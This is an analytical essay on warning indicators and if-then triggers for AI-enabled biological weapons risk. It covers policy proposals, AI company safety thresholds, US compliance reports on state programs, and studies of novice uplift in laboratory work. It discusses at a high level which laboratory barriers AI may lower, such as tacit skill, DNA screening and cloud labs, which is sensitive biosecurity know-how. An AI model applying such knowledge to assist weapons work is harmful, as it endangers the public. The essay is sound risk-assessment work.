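In 2023 the White House Situation Room told Panjabi that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

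Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed to treat sustained person-to-person transmission as the sign to act, and two sick relatives did not amount to that. He and health officials then compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise.

An indicator paired in advance with a specific action is called a trigger. Panjabi says this one kept officials from dismissing a real emergency and from escalating a false one. The Cambodian case demonstrates only the second benefit, since no pandemic followed. The outbreak was also easier to judge than a suspected weapons program, because officials knew from past years roughly how many patients to expect and hospitals had no motive to hide them. The trigger gave officials certainty but also delayed them, because a pandemic may already have begun once a flu virus is spreading steadily between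 people.

The main advantage of a trigger is that people debate it before they are under pressure. If Israeli leaders had decided before October 1973 how large an Egyptian build-up would require a partial call-up of reserves, they would have found it harder to dismiss the build-up.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, applied the idea to AI in a 2024 essay on "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays the model until certain safeguards are in place. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

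The response should match the strength of the warning sign. In the invented military example, cancelled leave raised the chance of an attack to about 4 percent, and a report of a wartime command raised it to about 34 percent. As a rough rule, acting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If putting border units on alert costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, a 4 percent chance justifies it. If calling up the reserves costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the government should wait for a sign as strong as the wartime command report.

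### Panjabi's three developments

Panjabi is looking for evidence that someone without advanced biological expertise has used AI to overcome experimental problems that once required an expert's judgment. He also wants AI models to be independently tested before release, because he does not think companies' voluntary disclosures are enough.

He is also watching for someone to order an AI-generated DNA sequence of concern from a DNA manufacturer or run one through an automated laboratory. The action paired with this sign is to build watermarking and tracing tools for biological design software, which the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, of which he is a member, has recommended.

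The remaining development is firm evidence that, because of AI, people can do dangerous biological work with "substantially" less laboratory practice than before. In that case, Panjabi wants wider screening where digital designs become physical products: at DNA manufacturers, cloud laboratories (which run experiments for remote customers) and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA on the buyer's premises). He notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on such screening has not advanced since January.

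Panjabi deliberately does not count an AI answering a dangerous biological question as a warning sign. Carrying out a research protocol takes more than a model that can write one, and he thinks AI has not yet removed the need for synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory. When Anthropic disclosed its five cases, he thought the most useful question was what the AI could and could not help each user do. Bill Gates had recently warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attack in 2026. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but says no response followed because nobody had decided what the response should be.

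His list only loosely fits his own definition of a trigger. In Cambodia, sustained transmission would have led the government to spend money on vaccines, but most of the actions in the AI list are ways of making the sign visible. Nobody can trace a DNA order to an AI tool by its watermark unless the tool was already adding watermarks, so governments would have to take that action before the sign appeared. The same is true of testing models before release. Wider screening comes closer to a response, since a government could expand it after learning that dangerous work had become easier, but the word "substantially" doesn't specify how much easier.

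Of the three signs, only the suspicious DNA order involves a particular customer, so a supplier could refuse the order or call the police. Evidence that novices in general need less skill does not identify anyone to investigate.

### Earlier lists

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published an earlier list in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The Defense Department had asked for a way to judge which advances in biotechnology deserved the most concern. The National Academies committee ranked about a dozen capabilities by how usable the technology was, how well it would work as a weapon, what skills and resources it required, and how well defenders could respond. It then listed the bottlenecks holding each capability back and the developments that might remove them.

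This is a list of technology indicators, and its logic resembles Grabo's. She asked what an army must do before it can attack, and the committee asked what must become possible before anyone could misuse a given technology. But an army's preparations suggest that it may intend to attack, while the removal of a bottleneck is weak evidence of intent to cause harm, because scientists usually do it for medicine. AI plays only a small part in the report, which predates today's language models.

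In 2024 Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*. They recommended watching four areas. The first is whether general-purpose models can give good instructions for advanced experiments, and the second is whether cloud laboratories and automation are reducing the need for experimental expertise. The other two are dual-use research fields, the study of why some people are genetically more susceptible to infections and the precise engineering of viruses.

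Drexel and Withers recommended stronger screening by DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories, regular government assessments of AI models, and better technical safeguards. They would consider licensing a small set of biological design tools only if catastrophic capabilities began to appear. The licensing proposal is close to a trigger because it makes a burdensome measure depend on a future warning sign.

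Drexel and Withers's advice has had mixed results. In 2024 the US government issued rules on screening DNA orders for federally funded buyers. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise them within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 assigned a federal testing centre to evaluate models for biological risks, which is much closer to what Drexel and Withers wanted. Panjabi's 2026 concern about hands-on experience largely repeats the one they raised about laboratory expertise two years earlier.

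In March 2025, the National Academies reported in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could design fairly simple biological molecules, including toxins, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. The report therefore recommended watching data as well as models. Under its "if-then" strategy, agencies would look for a certain capability once a certain kind of dataset appeared, and for a certain product once that capability appeared.

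This is a sensible way to get earlier warning, because researchers have to collect data before they can train a model on it. But at each "then" in the sequence, the committee told agencies what to monitor next, and it mostly left open what they should do if they found something.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI commissioned the report, but Trump revoked the order two months before the report was published. About six months after publication, researchers announced that they had used AI to generate the modified bacterial virus that Bengio and colleagues describe, so part of the committee's account of what AI could not do needed to be reexamined.

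### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have gone further than governments in pairing warning signs with actions, partly because the actions concern their own products. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies' safety frameworks implement these promises.

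OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training to create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development, because somebody could steal the model or misuse it inside the company.

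Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a lower threshold for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for substantial help to a moderately resourced state program that already had expert staff. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to use filters to block dangerous answers and strengthen security against theft of the model. It also promised to notify the US government.

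Google DeepMind adds an "alert threshold" below its main one to give itself time to prepare. This is the closest the frameworks come to strategic warning. Under its 2025 framework, Meta starts from a feared outcome, such as a low-skilled group obtaining a known biological weapon, and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable it. If so, and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model.

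Companies treated several of these thresholds as crossed in 2025:

- In May, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.
- In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks by itself, as High. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.
- In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping with weapons of mass destruction.

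Anthropic and OpenAI took these steps as precautions, without claiming proof that their models could help a novice build a weapon. Citing the decisions as proof that novices can now make biological weapons repeats the British mistake over Iraqi plague of treating grounds for a precaution as a factual claim.

The companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Outside rules limit this freedom a little. For example, a California law signed in September 2025 required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but let them decide where to set the thresholds.

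### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the Accord calls for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This monitoring should cover risks including biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

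The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with only a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

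Panjabi objects that the Accord leaves companies largely free to design their own safeguards and decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. The Accord adds people to watch for danger but gives them no common list of warning signs and no agreed response. An auditor could confirm that a company's biological safeguards work as the company intended, even if the company had set its threshold far too high. Five of the six signatories had promised more on this point in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and hold back models that exceeded them.

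The outside auditor is still better than relying entirely on a company's own word. It partly meets Panjabi's call for independent testing, but the auditor in Mascellino's account checks the company's controls, a narrower task than finding out what a model would let a novice do. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to pass a finding to a government. The Accord also does not cover foreign developers or most of the laboratories that make specialised biological models.

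### What the United States looks for in state programs

For state programs, the best public guide to official thinking is the annual American report on compliance with arms control treaties. In the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, the US State Department (2025) defines a biological warfare program as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for use as a weapon. It states that such a program would probably include at least one of the following:

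- work on agents or on devices to spread them, for use as a weapon
- facilities that produce these things or are meant to
- training, doctrine or plans for using agents as a weapon
- actual or attempted use

This list works better as a definition than as a set of indicators, because its first two items depend on intent, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Training and doctrine are more useful indicators, because an army has few innocent reasons to plan a biological attack, but analysts would probably need a document or an insider to learn about them.

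The department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs and are violating the Convention. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and cites continuing renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses as weapons. The report says North Korea has a dedicated national program and can genetically engineer biological products.

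The report is less definite about Iran. The department thinks Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research and could use legitimate health research to produce lethal agents if its leaders asked. But it does not know whether the leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it says it has difficulty telling some permitted Iranian work from prohibited work. The department also raises concerns about Chinese military research on marine toxins and says it cannot determine whether China eliminated a program that the United States believes ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

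AI comes up in only one sentence, in the pages on China, where the department judges that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. This judgment is about capability, and almost any country with trained biologists could use the tools this way. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", which presents the capability as actual use. American estimates of Iraq made a similar shift, from "could" to "has", over several years.

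The department also gives weight to the declarations that members are supposed to submit each year. A missing declaration is a poor indicator by itself. More than 110 of the treaty's 186 members submitted one in 2024, but over a third did not, and most of those are under no suspicion. Of the four states of concern, North Korea has submitted nothing since 1990 and Iran only two declarations since 2011, but Russia and China submit theirs every year. Omissions from a declaration can be more informative if analysts know about them from another source. For instance, China has never declared the two sites where the United States believes it once produced biological weapons.

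The report does not commit the United States to any particular response to a finding. The United States has sanctioned Russian institutes and companies, but for North Korea, which the US State Department also considers in violation, the next steps are to keep monitoring and to assess whether talks are feasible. The department has reported concerns about Iran and China since 1993. It says complete declarations from Iran might help clarify that country's activities, but it does not specify what would be enough to end its suspicions about either country.

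In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what signs the system would look for, who would supply the data or what would happen if it found a possible violation.

Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that verification would need sustained human oversight and purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit. They think its legitimacy would depend on multilateral cooperation and international standards, and that AI could assist people's judgment about compliance but not replace it. This limit is reasonable. AI could sort through far more declarations, publications and trade records than any group of analysts, but it would face the same shortage of confirmed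 past programs to learn from and could not make up for the lack of access to buildings and staff.

### The proposals side by side

The table shows what each proposal would have people watch, who could see the sign and what would follow.

| Proposal | What the sign concerns | Who could observe it | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panjabi: a non-expert overcomes expert-level problems with AI | Technology, shown by one person's use of it | Independent evaluators | Independent testing before release |
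| Panjabi: somebody orders or runs an AI-generated sequence of concern | Individual or group | DNA manufacturers, automated laboratories | Watermarking and tracing tools |
| Panjabi: AI reduces the need for hands-on experience | Technology | Researchers and evaluators | Wider screening of DNA and laboratory services |
| National Academies, 2018 | Technology | Scientists, defence officials | A new assessment of the concern |
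| Center for a New American Security, 2024 | Technology | Government evaluators, researchers | Screening, safeguards, possibly licensing |
| National Academies, 2025 | Technology, including data | Government agencies, scientists | A search for the next sign |
| Company thresholds | Technology | The company | Safeguards, or delay of the model |
| White House Accord | Technology | The company and its auditor | Repairs overseen by the board |
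| Compliance report | State program | Intelligence agencies | Monitoring, diplomacy, sometimes sanctions |
| Proposed AI verification system | State program | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Most of the indicators in the table concern technology. Only the suspicious DNA order points to a particular person or group. The action paired with it is a tool for tracing designs, and there is no agreed step for dealing with the customer. Anthropic banned the accounts in its five cases, but none of these proposals settles what a government should do with such a report.

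Signs of AI use in a state program are almost entirely missing. The compliance report relies on buildings, declarations and military research, which analysts could have looked for in the 1980s. Its one sentence on AI does not describe anything China has done. The last column is also weak for states, because no government has publicly committed to a specific response.

Some of these gaps probably exist only in the public proposals, and classified work may already fill them. An agency that published its best signs of a secret program would be telling the people who run it what to hide, and scientists have similar reasons to be vague about dangerous research.

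## Do the indicators track what matters or what is easy to measure?

Most public proposals concern what AI models can do, largely because outsiders can test a model but cannot visit a secret laboratory. This is a reasonable place to start, but it risks measurability bias, the tendency to watch what is easy to count instead of what matters most. For example, the analysts who listed bombing targets in Iraq in 1991 looked for fences and air-handling equipment because these were visible from outside. Using such signs does no harm as long as analysts remember that they chose them partly for convenience.

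### What the debriefers wanted to know

When Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992, he could describe kinds of weapons that Western governments had barely suspected. According to Smithson, he recalled that the first intelligence officers to question him were far more concerned with "counting beans" than with these new weapons. Quantities mattered, because they limited how large an attack the Soviet Union could make. But Cold War intelligence officers had long experience counting missiles and factories, and they probably found it much harder to report on what scientists had learned to do.

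A senior scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute dismissed Alibek's account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". The scientific debriefers could not see why any army would want to alter germs when some natural ones were already deadly enough. Officials began to accept Alibek's claims only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. The scientist's disbelief was closer to mirror-imaging than to measurability bias, but the two can reinforce each other, because officers who cannot judge a claim about new science are likely to fall back on questions whose answers they know how to check.

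Serguei Popov, who had worked on some of the most advanced Soviet projects, said American intelligence officials did not question him until eight years after he arrived in the United States. Even then, they mostly asked whether weapons expertise or materials might spread from four former Soviet facilities, and showed little interest in his own work. He and Alibek complained that their debriefers asked the wrong questions, did not understand the technical details and missed the strategic importance of what the Soviet Union could do.

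These are two men's memories of how others treated them, and both had reason to think their own knowledge important. Still, their complaints agree, and Popov is less likely to have misremembered an eight-year delay than the tone of a conversation.

### Skill, teamwork and management

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons programs, have argued for years that threat assessments give too much weight to equipment, materials and published science. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past programs advanced or stalled largely because of tacit knowledge, teamwork and management. People pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working together, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another until somebody experienced comes to help. Managers who keep scientists apart for security also stop them from learning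 from each other.

Smithson's two case studies mostly support this argument. Soviet laboratories often lacked the most advanced equipment, yet Western visitors marvelled at what the scientists had achieved through ingenuity and years of painstaking work. Iraq bought equipment abroad and at first recruited top graduates, but by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling party counted for more in the program than grades and technical skill. Officials also approved scientists' pet projects without necessarily understanding them. UN inspectors concluded that in 1991 Iraq was still years away from mastering how to spread its agents effectively. Analysts who judged both programs by their equipment would have underrated the Soviet laboratories and overrated the Iraqi ones.

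The Soviet case also shows a limit to the argument. Soviet managers kept their scientists extremely isolated from one another, and the program still made great progress. A state with tens of thousands of staff and two decades to work can apparently make progress despite organisation bad enough to make a small group fail.

Skill, teamwork and management leave few traces that anyone can count. A satellite can photograph a new building and a customs record can list an imported machine, but analysts usually need an insider to tell them whether the people in the building are good at their work.

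Writing for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Vogel recently applied this point to the AI tools governments might use to detect weapons programs. She accepts that AI could search scientific papers, purchasing records, patents and satellite images for signs of illicit research. But she argues that these systems depend on data people can quantify or codify, so they are not useful for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work. She also thinks they have limited ability to infer intent.

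Her first point needs some qualification, because a language model can read a defector's interview as easily as a table of imports. Getting the interview is the harder problem. For eight years no American intelligence officer had recorded what Popov knew, so there was nothing for software to search. AI tools could even worsen measurability bias if agencies put more effort into the records they can now process easily and less into finding and questioning people.

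### What written biology tests measure

The same problem arises when researchers test AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring key. Written biology benchmarks test whether a model can recall facts, find mistakes in a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

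*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis 2026) recommends treating such tests like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims their measurement supports. Choosing the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unaided. Finding an error that a test writer has added to a published procedure is not direct evidence that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed for an unknown reason. Batalis concludes that each test measures something narrow, not that the tests are bad.

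Early attempts to measure uplift also relied on written work. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed studies in which volunteers used models from 2023 and early 2024 to gather information or plan an attack. One study had no comparison group limited to the internet, so it could not show that AI made a difference. Two larger studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues urged researchers to consider every stage between an idea and an attack, including materials, specialised skills and laboratories. Their reassuring conclusion about the models of 2024 has the same weakness as METR's striking figure for o3, because both come from scoring written work.

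### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory trials come closer to measuring what matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless biology exercise, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The researchers chose a practical test because untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. But the pilot had only about ten participants, too few to show reliably whether AI helped.

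Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial for Active Site, a research organisation. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on five tasks that resembled stages of virus research. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

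Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also more likely to reach nearly every intermediate step the researchers tracked.

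Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about a third of the time. They also pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that a large effect was unlikely.

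The models did very well on written tests but helped novices little. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong details, and four in ten participants with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

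### The British results

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found larger effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for one demanding kind of virus work with AI as with only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory and also reported that novices could succeed at hard practical tasks with AI. EconoTimes reports that the models still struggled to complete one kind of design task from start to finish. It also reports the institute's warning that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work.

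These findings are consistent with the Active Site trial. Writing a workable plan is a different task from carrying it out, and AI may help much more with the plan. The success of the institute's novices also doesn't establish uplift, because some of them might have succeeded without AI. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells.

UK AISI's newest published evaluation, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), examines whether AI agents can recreate specialised biological tools from limited public information. If they can, this could undermine developers' efforts to prevent misuse by keeping such tools closed.

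### How hard is tacit knowledge to acquire?

Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but both groups had a high success rate. This result supports an argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. They object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. In their view, a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They point out that thousands of students, some still in high school, take part in an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

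Students usually have teachers, so their success is weaker evidence that a person working in secret would succeed. More than nine in ten people in both groups of the Active Site trial also failed to complete the core sequence, even though the staff had supplied the laboratory and materials. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. They disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley less than their title suggests, because they discuss basic laboratory work and she discusses programs that tried to build complete weapons. Both positions imply that analysts should ask which skills a particular project needs, since "lacks tacit knowledge" could describe a gap of two weeks or ten years.

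### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations, concentrating on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. The original study counted 56 people with AI as having requested the correct materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had chosen a combination and method that could have worked. Many had requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made poor practical skill look like the main obstacle.

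If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical step may have been as high as 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical step anyway, so the true rate could be lower. Even so, bad advice from the models explains part of the poor result. The bias toward what is easy to measure affected even a study designed to go beyond written tests, because requests for materials were easier to record than what people did with them.

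Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle poorly worded questions much better than the older models did. They therefore expect new trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but they compared the quality of advice and did not test a new group of novices in a laboratory. The gap between written scores and practical help has probably narrowed, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

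Newer tests are also designed to resemble real laboratory work more closely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what the scientists should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose points for a sensible alternative.

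OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) uses 100 routine tasks that the company built from raw data, because tests based on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two more tests from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI's own test uses results that scientists have not yet made public and has a model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In the other, from Sequitur Research, the model carries out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. Such tests leave less room for memorised answers, a growing problem for older benchmarks, but they do not measure what a novice would do with the model's help.

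Practical trials are too slow to keep up with the models. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Written tests are much quicker, so they will often be nearly all the evidence available to officials who need an answer about this month's model.

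### What the results leave out

Even a perfect uplift trial would not show whether anyone intends to build a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people do, and that each has a 1 percent chance of completing the laboratory work without AI. If AI makes success five times as likely, the expected number who succeed rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A trial can estimate the fivefold increase but not how many people intend to build a weapon. If that number could be anywhere from 1 to 100, it is much more uncertain than Active Site's estimate of uplift.

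Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters who studied the trial also expected laboratory success to translate only partly into harm. They thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only their judgement, but it is a reason not to treat a laboratory ratio as an equal increase in danger.

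The Active Site trial also left out the factors that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers decisive. To study what AI could do for an individual, Hong and colleagues blocked outside help, so nobody worked in a team or under a manager. They also supplied the laboratory and tested novices, whereas a state would employ trained scientists. The trial is therefore much better evidence about lone beginners than about state programs, where the question is whether AI helps experts work faster or with fewer colleagues.

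### How strong is the case for counting?

Measurable indicators still have the advantage that other people can check them, score them against what happened and compare them from year to year, which is hard to do with an expert's impressions. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the Active Site count because the researchers had kept notebooks and conversations, but nobody could have checked the Army scientist's feeling that Alibek was describing a fantasy.

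Unaided expert judgement also has a poor record. Before the Active Site results came out, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27 percent of participants with AI would complete the core sequence, compared with 12 percent of those without it. They overestimated both figures and expected a large benefit that did not appear. After they saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but that does not mean they became more accurate.

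Broader evidence supports this. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. On average, fixed formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts using their own judgement.

This reply is convincing for questions about technology. Researchers can repeat a test on each new model, and the practical trials show that they can measure some hands-on skills that look impossible to measure, if they pay for a laboratory and wait for months.

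The reply is much weaker for finding a particular weapons program. Formulas beat experts when researchers can use many past cases with known outcomes to work out how much each sign should count, and too few biological weapons programs are known for that. A scoring system for suspects would therefore still depend on expert guesses about which signs matter.

Experts' poor record is also a reason to choose them better. Alibek's debriefings improved when someone with experience of weapons work joined, and Smithson recommends that agencies regularly consult former weapons scientists, inspectors and people who install laboratory equipment. Agencies can also record these experts' judgements and score them later, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, although for a hidden program it may take decades to learn whether they were right.

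## How does deception defeat an indicator list?

People who run an illegal weapons program know that foreign governments are looking for it, and they can change what those governments see. Denial means hiding true signs, for example by closing a city to foreigners. Deception means planting false ones, such as a cover story about what a factory makes. Governments with secret weapons usually do both.

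Denial makes an indicator list less informative. In the invented military example, cancelled leave had a diagnostic value of 4. If the army hides half of the cancellations that precede attacks, the value falls to 2. Seeing no cancelled leave also becomes less reassuring, because it lowers the chance of an attack from 1 percent to only about 0.75 percent, instead of 0.25 percent.

Deception can do more damage, because a false sign moves the estimate in the wrong direction. An analyst who accepts a cover story about a training exercise will worry less just before the attack. In *Stratagem*, a study of surprise and deception in modern wars, Whaley (1969) writes that the ultimate aim of deception is to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Grabo warned that "the most brilliant analysis may founder in the face of deception" (quoted in Bruce, 2020).

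### Why false signs are easy to believe

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Heuer, who later co-wrote the handbook on testing indicators, concluded that it is far easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change the target's mind.

Intelligence evidence is usually vague, and the vaguer it is, the more people rely on their expectations to interpret it. It also arrives a little at a time, so analysts can fit each new report into their existing view. They rarely have time to reconsider all the reports together. According to Heuer, the American post-mortem on the 1973 war found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never weighed the evidence as a whole.

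An impression can also persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. In one experiment, researchers told volunteers that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from invented ones. The volunteers' impressions of their own ability persisted even after they learned that these results had been assigned at random. A planted report may similarly continue to influence analysts after they learn that an enemy planted it.

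Heuer gives an extreme example from the Second World War, when British intelligence secretly controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one to make the others seem more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe he was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved. The American operation that falsely implied a secret biological weapons program probably benefited from the same tendency, since Soviet officials already doubted that the United States would give up such weapons.

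### How often has deception worked?

Whaley collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. In Heuer's summary, deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where someone attempted it, and in 79 percent of the cases it exploited what the victim already believed. One of Whaley's own tables shows surprise in 49 of 56 deceptions, a slightly lower 88 percent. The victim had some more or less specific warning in every case, so the deceivers did not need perfect secrecy.

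These figures probably overstate how well deception works. Whaley looked for cases that histories described as surprises or deceptions, and histories are less likely to mention a trick that failed. His collection is also a poor guide to how common deception is. Deception was present in 84 percent of the cases in that table, but Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus*, using a random sample of 40 historical battles, estimated that commanders use it in 30 to 53 percent of military operations. Most of the deceptions Whaley collected had to last only until an attack began. A weapons program has to keep its secret for years, which gives analysts more chances to notice a mistake but also more time to get used to the cover story.

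In ten of Whaley's cases, detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. Five of the plans were fake, and the enemy believed all of them. The other five were genuine, and the enemy dismissed four as fakes. The enemy therefore judged only one of the ten plans correctly, when random guessing would have got about five right. The sample is very small and somewhat biased toward errors, because if the enemy had believed a genuine plan, the attack would probably not have been a surprise, and Whaley would have had less reason to include it.

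### When suspicion makes things worse

Rejecting true information as a trick can be as serious a mistake as believing a false report. In November 1977, four years after Egypt's surprise attack on Israel, Israeli military intelligence judged that Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for preparing another attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

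Heuer thinks such mistakes may be common, because deception is a satisfying explanation that makes confusing events look planned and can fit almost any evidence. People also remember famous deceptions more easily than the many operations that involved none. Staff who watch for a particular event tend to overestimate how likely it is, because they have spent so much time imagining it.

Analysts who are more alert to deception can reject the wrong evidence. If they suspect that some of their information is false, they will usually discard whatever does not fit their existing view, and that may be the true part. For example, satellite images of Iraq showed a wall that contradicted Curveball's story, and analysts dismissed the wall as a fake instead of doubting him.

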